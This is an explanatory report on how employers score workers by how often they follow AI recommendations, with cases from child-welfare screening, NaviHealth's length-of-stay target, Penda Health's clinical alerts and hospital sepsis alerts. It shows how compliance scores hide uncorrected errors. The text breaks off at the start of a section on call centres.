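# When workers are scored on following AI recommendations: how compliance targets hide errors and how oversight can be repaired

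## How a recommendation becomes a measure of the worker

Many organisations use AI systems to advise employees on decisions that the employees still make or carry out themselves. The system may suggest a drug dose, a delivery route, a sentence to say to a caller or a quantity of fruit to order. Employees can usually decline the advice, but the software records each choice, so managers can count how often each employee accepts it. Some managers rate employees on that count, which rewards them for following the system even though they are there partly to catch its mistakes.

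A *recommendation* is an action or prediction that an AI system gives to a person who must decide or act, and an *override* is a decision to do something else. *The adherence gap*, an article by the grocery-ordering software company Afresh, gives an everyday example. The system recommends 14 cases of strawberries for Thursday's delivery, but the produce manager orders 6. The manager knows that the back room holds nine cases, not the four in the system's records, and that those nine arrived soft and will last two days instead of five. The manager also knows that last week's sales of 40 cases came from a two-for-$5 promotion and that the Thursday truck keeps arriving late. Facts like these, which are available to the worker but not to the system, are *private information*. They need not be secret, since anyone who walked into the back room could learn some of them. A hospital example might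 be a patient's dialysis catheter, which, Scientific American reports, led a nurse to refuse to give the fluids prompted by an AI sepsis alert.

The *compliance rate* is the share of recommendations that a worker follows. If the produce manager received 50 recommendations that morning and changed only the one for strawberries, the rate would be 98%. A *compliance score* is any rating, target, ranking or penalty that an employer bases on how closely a worker follows recommendations. An employer can log the rate without using it as a score.

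### The loop

Compliance scoring works as a loop with five steps.

1. The system recommends an action.
2. The worker accepts the recommendation or overrides it.
3. The software logs the choice.
4. Managers use the log to rate the worker.
5. Managers, vendors or developers read the same log as evidence about the system.

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a nearly complete example of this process. Since 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns administrative records about a family into a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Staff use it in deciding whether to send a report for investigation. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the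 software defaults to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

Staff do override the tool. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors. One worker described a high score that seemed to be based on the records of a father who the worker knew was in jail and out of contact with the child. Staff must give written reasons for overriding a high-risk default, and an internal analytics team meets monthly to discuss how often they do so. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff believed they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one supervisor explained.

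The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a "concurrence rate" of 61%, meaning that staff agreed with the tool on 61% of the reports it marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. A reader can't tell from this rate alone whether the advice that staff rejected in the other 39% of cases was good or bad.

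For a time, a fault in the live database caused the tool to display wrong scores in some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Staff sent 66% of the reports displayed as mandatory investigations on to an investigator, but only 57% of those that did not belong in that group. Staff had heard the call and could still consult the original records, so they could have noticed that a score was wrong. The 57% were not necessarily sent on by mistake, since a family with a lower score may still need a visit. But the difference suggests that some overrides reflected errors in the tool. An employer loses that information if staff start overriding less to please the analytics team.

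People who work with override logs disagree about whether they reflect the worker or the AI system. Afresh argues that an override rate often measures how wrong the system is about a particular store. Its competitor RELEX Solutions lists overrides as "the biggest issue of all" in how stores carry out head office's plans. Forrester's *Cure The Automation Hangover In Customer Service* advises companies to track when call-centre agents follow the AI's recommendations and when they don't, so that developers can correct the algorithm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) notes that rising override rates in hospitals raised both questions about the alert systems and worries about patient safety.

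### What a compliance rate counts

A recommendation may be right or wrong, and the worker may follow or override it, so there are four possible outcomes. The worker may follow right advice, or override it and do something worse, which is a *mistaken override*. The worker may also follow wrong advice, which leaves an *uncorrected error*, or replace it with a better action, which is a *correct override*. An uncorrected error counts as *over-reliance* only if the worker could have recognised that the advice was wrong.

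Written as shares of all recommendations:

compliance rate = right advice followed + uncorrected errors

right decisions = right advice followed + correct overrides

The compliance rate and the share of right decisions both include correct recommendations that the worker followed, but they have no other cases in common. If a worker follows a recommendation they would otherwise have overridden, the compliance rate rises by the same amount whether the override would have been correct or mistaken. The share of right decisions falls if the override would have been correct and rises if it would have been mistaken.

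Two studies that counted all four outcomes show how much the totals can differ. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined medication alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The alerts came from fixed rules, not a learned model, but the outcomes are counted the same way. Three clinicians reviewed the records behind 382 alerts and judged whether each alert and the doctor's response were appropriate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with some experience of buying or judging used cars decided whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

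| Share of all recommendations | Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Medication alerts (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 54.2% | 3.4% |
| Mistaken override | 20.8% | 3.9% |
| Uncorrected error | 15.3% | 2.1% |
| Correct override | 9.7% | 89.0% |
| **Compliance rate** | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| **Right decisions** | 63.9% | 92.4% |

(For the remaining 1.6% of medication alerts, the reviewers could not decide whether the doctor had responded well.)

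The Seoul doctors would score very badly on compliance, yet the reviewers thought they were nearly always right. However, the researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so the hospital's other alerts may well have been better, and the reviewers' independent judgements of the doctors' responses agreed only modestly. In the car study, people overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, so it isn't safe to assume that an override is probably a correction either. But those people saw much the same photographs and specifications as the model and had no other source of information to check.

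Mishra and colleagues also varied how much of the AI's reasoning people saw. The compliance rate rose from 64.9% with the least reasoning shown to 74.1% with the most. Correct decisions rose too, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because most of the advice was right. But uncorrected errors also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1% of all cases, and people got no better at telling good advice from bad. A manager who saw only the compliance rate would see a nine-point improvement but not the added errors.

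Even the split between "followed" and "overridden" can be unreliable. In Seoul, the log classed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed. Reviewers who read the patients' records found that at least 155 of those were overrides, because the doctor had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then issued it again within 48 hours. A worker who agrees with a recommendation might also have done the same thing without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counted acceptance only when a person had first disagreed with the AI. Few workplaces record a first opinion, so an ordinary compliance rate includes both advice that changed a decision and advice that merely matched one. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that alignment with an AI does not show when people were correct.

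### The forms a score takes

The simplest compliance score is a numerical target. An employer may ask workers to accept a minimum share of recommendations, or to keep results within a set margin of a predicted figure, as one US health insurer did with the length of patients' stays.

Other employers set no threshold and compare workers with their peers. A call-centre dashboard from Webex shows an agent's metrics beside the team's and highlights those on which the agent may be lagging. For grocers, Afresh's *Run Smarter Operations with Corporate Insights* advertises adherence tracking down to the individual employee, to help head office identify "coaching opportunities". Afresh treats overrides as evidence about its system, but this tracking also lets employers treat them as evidence about staff. Unlike a target, a ranking always puts somebody last, even in a month when every override was correct.

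An employer can instead make each override take more work. Allegheny County does this by requiring a supervisor's approval and a written reason. The tool's designers wanted the writing to slow people down and make them reflect, and it could also capture private information. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they found it tedious and rarely learned whether anyone had used what they wrote. The US government alleges a similar practice outside public services in its complaint against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the complaint, the software made a recommendation easy to accept and slower to decline, and RealPage's pricing advisers acted as a check on property managers to increase acceptance (Federal Register, 2025).

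Workers may also be disciplined for an override that turns out badly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for her patient's leukaemia. She said that she needed a physician's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The hospital disputed her account of the rules, saying that it recommends such protocols but does not require them, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". The kind of penalty she feared at least depends on whether the worker was right, but it applies only to overrides, so a nurse who follows a wrong alert does not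 risk it.

That dispute depends on the difference between formal scoring and informal pressure. Formal scoring is documented, as a target, a line in an appraisal or a rule about who must approve what. Informal pressure may be a manager's remark or the knowledge that someone reviews the numbers. Allegheny County says that its screeners always keep their discretion and acknowledges that some reported feeling pressure to follow the tool, and both can be true. Interviews with 13 people cannot establish that the analytics team had a limit in mind, but staff who believed in one had reason to act on it. Speare makes the same argument about call centres in *When Contact Center AI Starts Working Against Agents*, saying that prompts to agents become "implicit commands" once the system that issues them also feeds dashboards tied to pay or discipline. This is the opinion of a software executive, who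 does not measure how agents respond.

Some workers report having no choice about whether to follow a recommendation, which leaves no choice to score. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* describes a 2024 survey by the union, which campaigns against what it calls unproven AI. Among nurses in hospitals with algorithms that predict outcomes, 40% said they could not override the prediction.

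### Why employers count agreement

Employers measure compliance partly because they have already spent money on the system. Afresh observes that a grocer can buy the most accurate forecast on the market and get almost no value from it if store teams stop believing the orders on the screen. It says the usual response is to train the teams, "mandate compliance" and hold districts accountable. *Should AI Usage Be a Standalone Employee Performance Metric?* (Leddy, 2026) describes a related priority for many organisations, which is to maximise employees' use of generative AI. VKTR reports that the software firm Conductor rates its 250 employees on how effectively they use and champion AI. Such ratings don't measure compliance, because an employee can consult a system all day and still reject half of what it proposes.

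Employers may also think, with some justification, that the system is better on average than the people it advises. According to the county, before the Allegheny tool was introduced, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports to investigation, turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, and were inconsistent with one another. Workers can also have their own reasons for overriding a recommendation. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of a supermarket chain, notes that store managers may depart from automated orders because their incentives differ from the system's aim of minimising cost. An employer who suspects this will not assume that every override reflects expertise.

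The most common reason for scoring workers on agreement may be that it is easy to count. The log already records it for every worker every day, while checking correctness takes people and time. The Seoul hospital's system produced 39,286 alerts in eleven months, and the three clinicians reviewed fewer than one in a hundred of them. In Allegheny County, the outcome that the tool predicts can take two years to appear. Afresh recommends that grocers use adherence as a leading indicator, partly because it "moves immediately", while figures for waste and sales arrive late and are also affected by weather, promotions and new competitors nearby.

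## Health care: length-of-stay targets and unresolved alerts

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, scored staff on how closely patients' stays matched a prediction. Its subsidiary NaviHealth manages the care of older people who have left hospital but still need rehabilitation, usually in a nursing home. These patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of Medicare, the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, and the private plans must cover the same services. But an insurer saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

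Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal NaviHealth documents and interviewed former employees about how the company used its forecasts to rate staff.

### NaviHealth's 1% target

NaviHealth's forecasting tool is called nH Predict. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million, then estimates the length of stay and gives a discharge date. For one man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it forecast a stay of 17 days.

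The case manager follows the patient's progress and decides whether to press for more time or recommend stopping payment. One of NaviHealth's doctors then makes the final decision. Overriding nH Predict usually means giving a patient more days than it forecast, so the case manager has to ask for them and the doctor has to agree.

According to the documents, NaviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients. If nH Predict forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target required their combined stays to be under 101 days.

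If one of those ten patients gets pneumonia and needs five extra days, the case manager misses the target unless the other nine together stay four fewer days than forecast. The extension becomes easier to absorb as the caseload grows, but only slowly, as the table shows. The table's last row assumes that every patient has a 17-day forecast.

| If one patient needs five extra days | 3% target (2022) | 1% target (2023) |
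|---|---|---|
| Days allowed per 100 forecast | 103 | 101 |
| Days the other patients must save, if the total forecast is 100 days | 2 | 4 |
| Total forecast needed if nobody leaves early | 167 days | 500 days |
| Patients needed to reach that total | 10 | 30 |

One case manager had 27 patients, and the list had recently grown to 40 in a single week. For 27 patients with 17-day forecasts, the 1% allowance is about four and a half days across the whole list, so a single five-day extension would exceed it.

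Some forecasts miss by much more than five days. In 2020, before NaviHealth set these targets, UnitedHealthcare's algorithm forecast a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg. The insurer stopped paying soon after the 15 days ended, when she still couldn't put weight on the leg and staff were moving her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months, and a judge later ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. To still meet the 2023 target after one stay like hers, a case manager would need about 400 other patients to leave exactly on time.

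The target would be hard to meet even if the forecasts were right on average. Suppose the time each patient needs differs from the forecast with a standard deviation of seven days. For 27 patients whose recoveries don't affect one another, the standard deviation of the total would be about 36 days (7 × √27), eight times the allowance. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the time they needed would miss the target about 45% of the time by chance. Averaging over a year would reduce the effect of chance, but NaviHealth also gave staff a monthly breakdown of their results.

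Unlike a compliance rate, this kind of score doesn't count how many recommendations a worker followed. A case manager could meet the target with 27 wrong forecasts, as long as the patients who left too early balanced those who stayed longer. The score also encourages only shorter stays, since an early departure never counts against anyone. The 2023 document specified that the 1% included "short stays", in which a patient chose to recover at home or quickly went back to hospital. If NaviHealth counted those stays at their actual length, a patient who deteriorated and returned to hospital on the fourth day of a 17-day forecast would have let the case manager's other patients exceed their forecasts by 13 more days in total.

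### What staff and the company said

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that the forecast changed from a guide into a deadline after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020. One said "it became a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences." Supervisors asked why patients had stayed past their dates and did not accept "they were still ill" as an answer. In earlier interviews, other former employees said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining.

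Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. She described a 78-year-old man who had undergone knee surgery and still couldn't manage the stairs in his home when his discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation told her he wasn't going to do that. Lynch also said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for him, so the forecast may not have been the only obstacle.

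Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what patients were likely to need, but they complained about how managers applied it. One supported its use because most people want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there.

UnitedHealth said NaviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to deny it. It said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it does not review employees solely on how closely they keep to the forecast. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson added that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a case manager missed the target, and that the company did not apply it to the care of individual patients.

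These statements don't contradict the documents. A target can be one measure among several and still affect what people do, particularly if supervisors look more closely at those who miss it. The documents also show that the targets existed, so that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It is much less certain how many patients lost care because of the targets. Ross and Herman interviewed three former employees, including Lynch, for the article on the targets. NaviHealth's doctors could refuse an extension no matter how hard a case manager pressed for it, and all three said that the doctors refused most of their requests.

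But the case managers were the ones who could notice when a forecast didn't fit. They talked to patients and visited nursing homes, and the doctors would mostly see what they had learned only if somebody wrote it down and argued for it. Even then, the doctors might not read it. When staff complained in 2021 that a NaviHealth doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Some of the denials that upset staff that year involved patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. NaviHealth said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read all of a patient's documents.

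One training document suggested how case managers should respond if a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is reasonable if the case manager is free to act on the answer, but a case manager close to the 1% limit has a reason to hope the nurse has no answer.

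The accuracy of the forecasts is also unclear, because the company couldn't point to any peer-reviewed study that checked nH Predict's discharge dates against what happened to patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told the reporters that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It depends partly on whether a patient has family at home and can afford to stay. A model trained on past stays therefore learns how long people stayed, which may be shorter or longer than they needed.

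### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also writes that the often-quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is based on denials that patients successfully appealed, not on all of the tool's forecasts.

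A fairly narrow part of the case survives. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law pre-empted several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, but the plaintiffs say that an algorithm decided them. So the court doesn't have to decide whether a 1% target is lawful in general, or even whether the forecasts were accurate.

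The target could still matter as evidence, because it is harder to argue that staff made the decisions if they had little practical freedom to depart from a forecast. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, therefore required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about rehabilitation. UnitedHealth had produced these only for medical directors. The order reaches back to November 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare how the company rated staff before and after July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, also noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted NaviHealth and nH Predict. That increase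 alone can't show whether the additional denials were wrong.

Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for nH Predict's data, rules and source code. The plaintiffs may therefore learn more about how UnitedHealth scored its staff than about how well the tool works, although the company must also produce its documents analysing or discussing the tool. UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, and Elkins left that question for later.

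No answer is likely soon. The District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to represent all affected patients. The two sides can gather facts until March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, they were still disputing what the case would cover. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

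### Penda Health's "left in red" rate

Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, scored clinicians on their use of AI Consult, a tool meant to catch their mistakes. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool and what happened to the quality of care.

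AI Consult uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with instructions that cover Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures. It works in the background during a visit.

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next part.
2. The software sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
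4. The clinician changes the record or leaves it as it is.
5. If the clinician changes it, the model checks the new version and returns a new colour.

A visit counts as "left in red" if the last check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, came back red. Penda's managers used the share of these visits as their main measure of whether clinicians were acting on the tool's most serious warnings.

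Because the same model does the second check, the rate measures whether the clinician ended up with a record that the model accepts. If the model wrongly objects to a good prescription, a clinician who keeps it leaves the visit in red, while one who switches to a worse drug that the model prefers gets a better score.

The repeated check has an advantage over a simple count of accepted advice. A clinician who has information the model lacks can type it in, and the alert may clear without any change to the treatment. The information is then on record, and the clinician's score doesn't suffer. This didn't always work. One clinician complained that the tool "rates me red" for prescribing injections, even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Another said it flagged a single immediate dose as incomplete treatment.

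A clinician can also clear an alert by improving the notes without changing the patient's care. Better notes may still be worthwhile, since the next person to see the patient will read them.

Penda's managers recognised that a clinician with a high rate of unresolved alerts might not have seen them, might have dismissed them without reading them, or might have read them and disagreed. The managers wanted to know which so that they could fix the problem.

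### Coaching, rankings and fewer errors

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from the end of January 2025. For the other half, it ran the tool in *shadow mode*, where the software checked their records and logged the results without showing the clinicians, so Penda could calculate how many of their visits would have been left in red.

During the first month, clinicians received training but no further encouragement, and the tool made little difference, with both groups leaving 35–40% of visits in red. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, judged most of them good, and worried that clinicians were ignoring them. From March they appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic to coach the others. They also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by where they stood.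 Korom and colleagues describe this as a social incentive and mention no effect on pay.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the tool and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't. Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it, since the share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. But the improvement was uneven. The clinician who ranked ahead of 90% of the others went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while those with the highest rates slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that this group had lost interest.

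An unresolved-alert rate of zero means that the clinician satisfied every red alert, including any that were wrong. Experts later reviewed a sample of red alerts and found that a small share were wrong.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits, drawn at random from the 39,849 in the study, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Between March and mid-April, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Errors in taking a patient's history fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%.

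The ratings can also test the score. If the left-in-red rate is a good measure of clinicians, visits that ended in red should contain more errors than visits that ended in green.

| Visits with an error, by final colour | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

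The final colour of an alert was related to whether the clinician had made an error in history, diagnosis and treatment, but not in tests. That is much more evidence than anyone has published about NaviHealth's 1% target, and it gives Penda a reason to pay attention to the rate of alerts left in red. But the doctors still found an error in a third of visits where the final colour for treatment was green. The figures are also averages across many visits, so a manager can't use them to judge whether a particular clinician was right to leave a particular alert in red.

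In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower among clinicians with the tool, and that difference could easily have been chance. The coaching and rankings may have contributed to the later improvement, but Penda changed other things at about the same time. It revised the instructions to the model and rebuilt the software after finding that alerts were arriving too slowly to be useful. Clinicians also had longer to get used to the tool. No group had the improved tool without the rankings, so the study can't separate their effects.

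The size of the benefit is uncertain for other reasons too. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, and a busy clinic would have to take that time from something else.

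Two deaths during the study show why Penda wanted clinicians to take the alerts seriously. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool. The tool, running in shadow mode, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with access, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early on, when the alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no reported case in which following the tool had harmed a patient.

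### The trial of patients' outcomes

Korom and colleagues found fewer errors in the AI group's records but no clear difference in patients' health. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a separate trial at Penda's 16 clinics that mainly measured patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. The main outcome was "treatment failure" within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering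 harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases qualified.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians (odds ratio 0.77).

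The two results can point in opposite directions because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the groups ended up with different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13% respectively. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure whoever sees them, a group with more of those patients will look worse. Comparing patients within the same clinic reduces this problem, and those estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain by itself.

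The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could cut the odds of treatment failure by almost half or raise them by 8%. The interval includes 1, meaning no effect, so the trial doesn't show that patients benefited, though a benefit remains possible because most of the interval lies below 1. In absolute terms, the plausible range runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer.

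The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could settle the question only if the effect was large. If the tool prevented one failure in five, the trial would probably have missed it, though many clinics would welcome that benefit for four US cents a patient. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the study. Six patients died during the trial, and an independent review found no link to the tool.

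The 2026 trial also provides little evidence about scoring, because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool. They wanted to see how it worked in routine care, and they measured what happened to patients. The 2025 study combined the tool with coaching and rankings, but it measured errors in records. Neither study randomly assigned some clinicians to be ranked and others not, so nobody yet knows whether showing clinicians their left-in-red rates has helped patients at Penda.

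### Sepsis alerts and the nurses who doubt them

Many US hospitals use software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff to act. Hesitating over an alert can be dangerous. Hospitals may not score staff numerically on how they respond, but pressure to comply still comes from protocols, the need for approval and the fear of discipline.

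Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*) about an elderly woman who arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with so much fluid, which might flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

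The alert may have been correct. It was meant to identify patients who might have sepsis, and the magazine doesn't report whether this woman had it. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol called for after the alert. A prediction can be right even when the action that follows from it is wrong for a particular patient, and a log that recorded only whether the nurse followed the sepsis protocol wouldn't show the difference.

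The AI Incident Database (2026) notes that this is one nurse's account, given a few years after the event. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. The doctor's decision suggests that Hart's concern was reasonable, but it can't show what the fluids would have done.

Hart could point to a catheter, but Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who followed a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, couldn't see why the algorithm had flagged her patient. That made the alert hard to dispute. The protocol also required something less dangerous of her, a blood test. The test carries some risk of infection and adds to the patient's costs, but it could have revealed sepsis that she had missed. Requiring a doctor's approval to skip it is easier to defend than requiring approval to withhold a large volume of fluid from someone with failing kidneys.

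Other nurses report similar rules. Becker's Hospital Review describes a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses in which 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, only 17% said they were permitted to override it, while 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor and 31% weren't allowed to override it at all. The nurses judged for themselves which prompts were bad, and a campaigning union collected their answers, so the survey is better evidence about the rules than about the quality of the software.

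Penalties aren't the only reason nurses may follow a bad alert. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over what they can see for themselves. Abolishing every approval rule wouldn't change their trust in the algorithm.

Alerts can cause trouble even when a hospital doesn't require staff to agree with them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that staff must assess every patient flagged by a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half of the alerts are false alarms and says they take nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

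However, some alerts do help patients get treated sooner. *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, by American Medical Association writer Smith, describes research on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed by Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. Over two years at five hospitals, the system flagged 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers later identified. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order typically came nearly two hours sooner than when clinicians confirmed it later, dismissed it or never dealt with it.

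The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their illness presented. But clinicians may confirm the most obvious cases fastest, and they would probably have treated those quickly without the alert, so the alert may not account for all of the two-hour difference. The comparison also includes only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out every patient whose clinician was right to dismiss an alert.

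Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those cases, so a nurse at one of these hospitals who doubted an alert would often have been right, even though the system was useful. It seems to have helped that clinicians looked at the alerts promptly and then made up their own minds. A hospital could hold staff to that by measuring how quickly they assess a flagged patient. If it measured how often they agreed with the alert, it would be asking them to treat many people for an illness they didn't have.

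Another warning system, CONCERN, depends on nurses' doubts. Developed at Columbia University, it uses how often nurses check on a patient, and notes such as "seems off", to estimate whether the patient is deteriorating. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in early results it gave warnings between 5 and 26 hours before traditional methods. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* covers a later randomised trial at several hospitals, which found fewer deaths and less sepsis when staff could see the warnings. The software can detect a nurse's worry only if the nurse still acts on it by going back to check on a patient whom no alert has flagged.

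## Call centres: live prompts and automated call scoring

A call-centre agent can get AI advice throughout every call, whereas a nurse may see a few sepsis alerts in a shift. After the call, a second system may score what the agent said. Together, the two systems can work as a compliance score even if nobody counts how many suggestions the agent accepted.

### Two systems with the same idea of a good call

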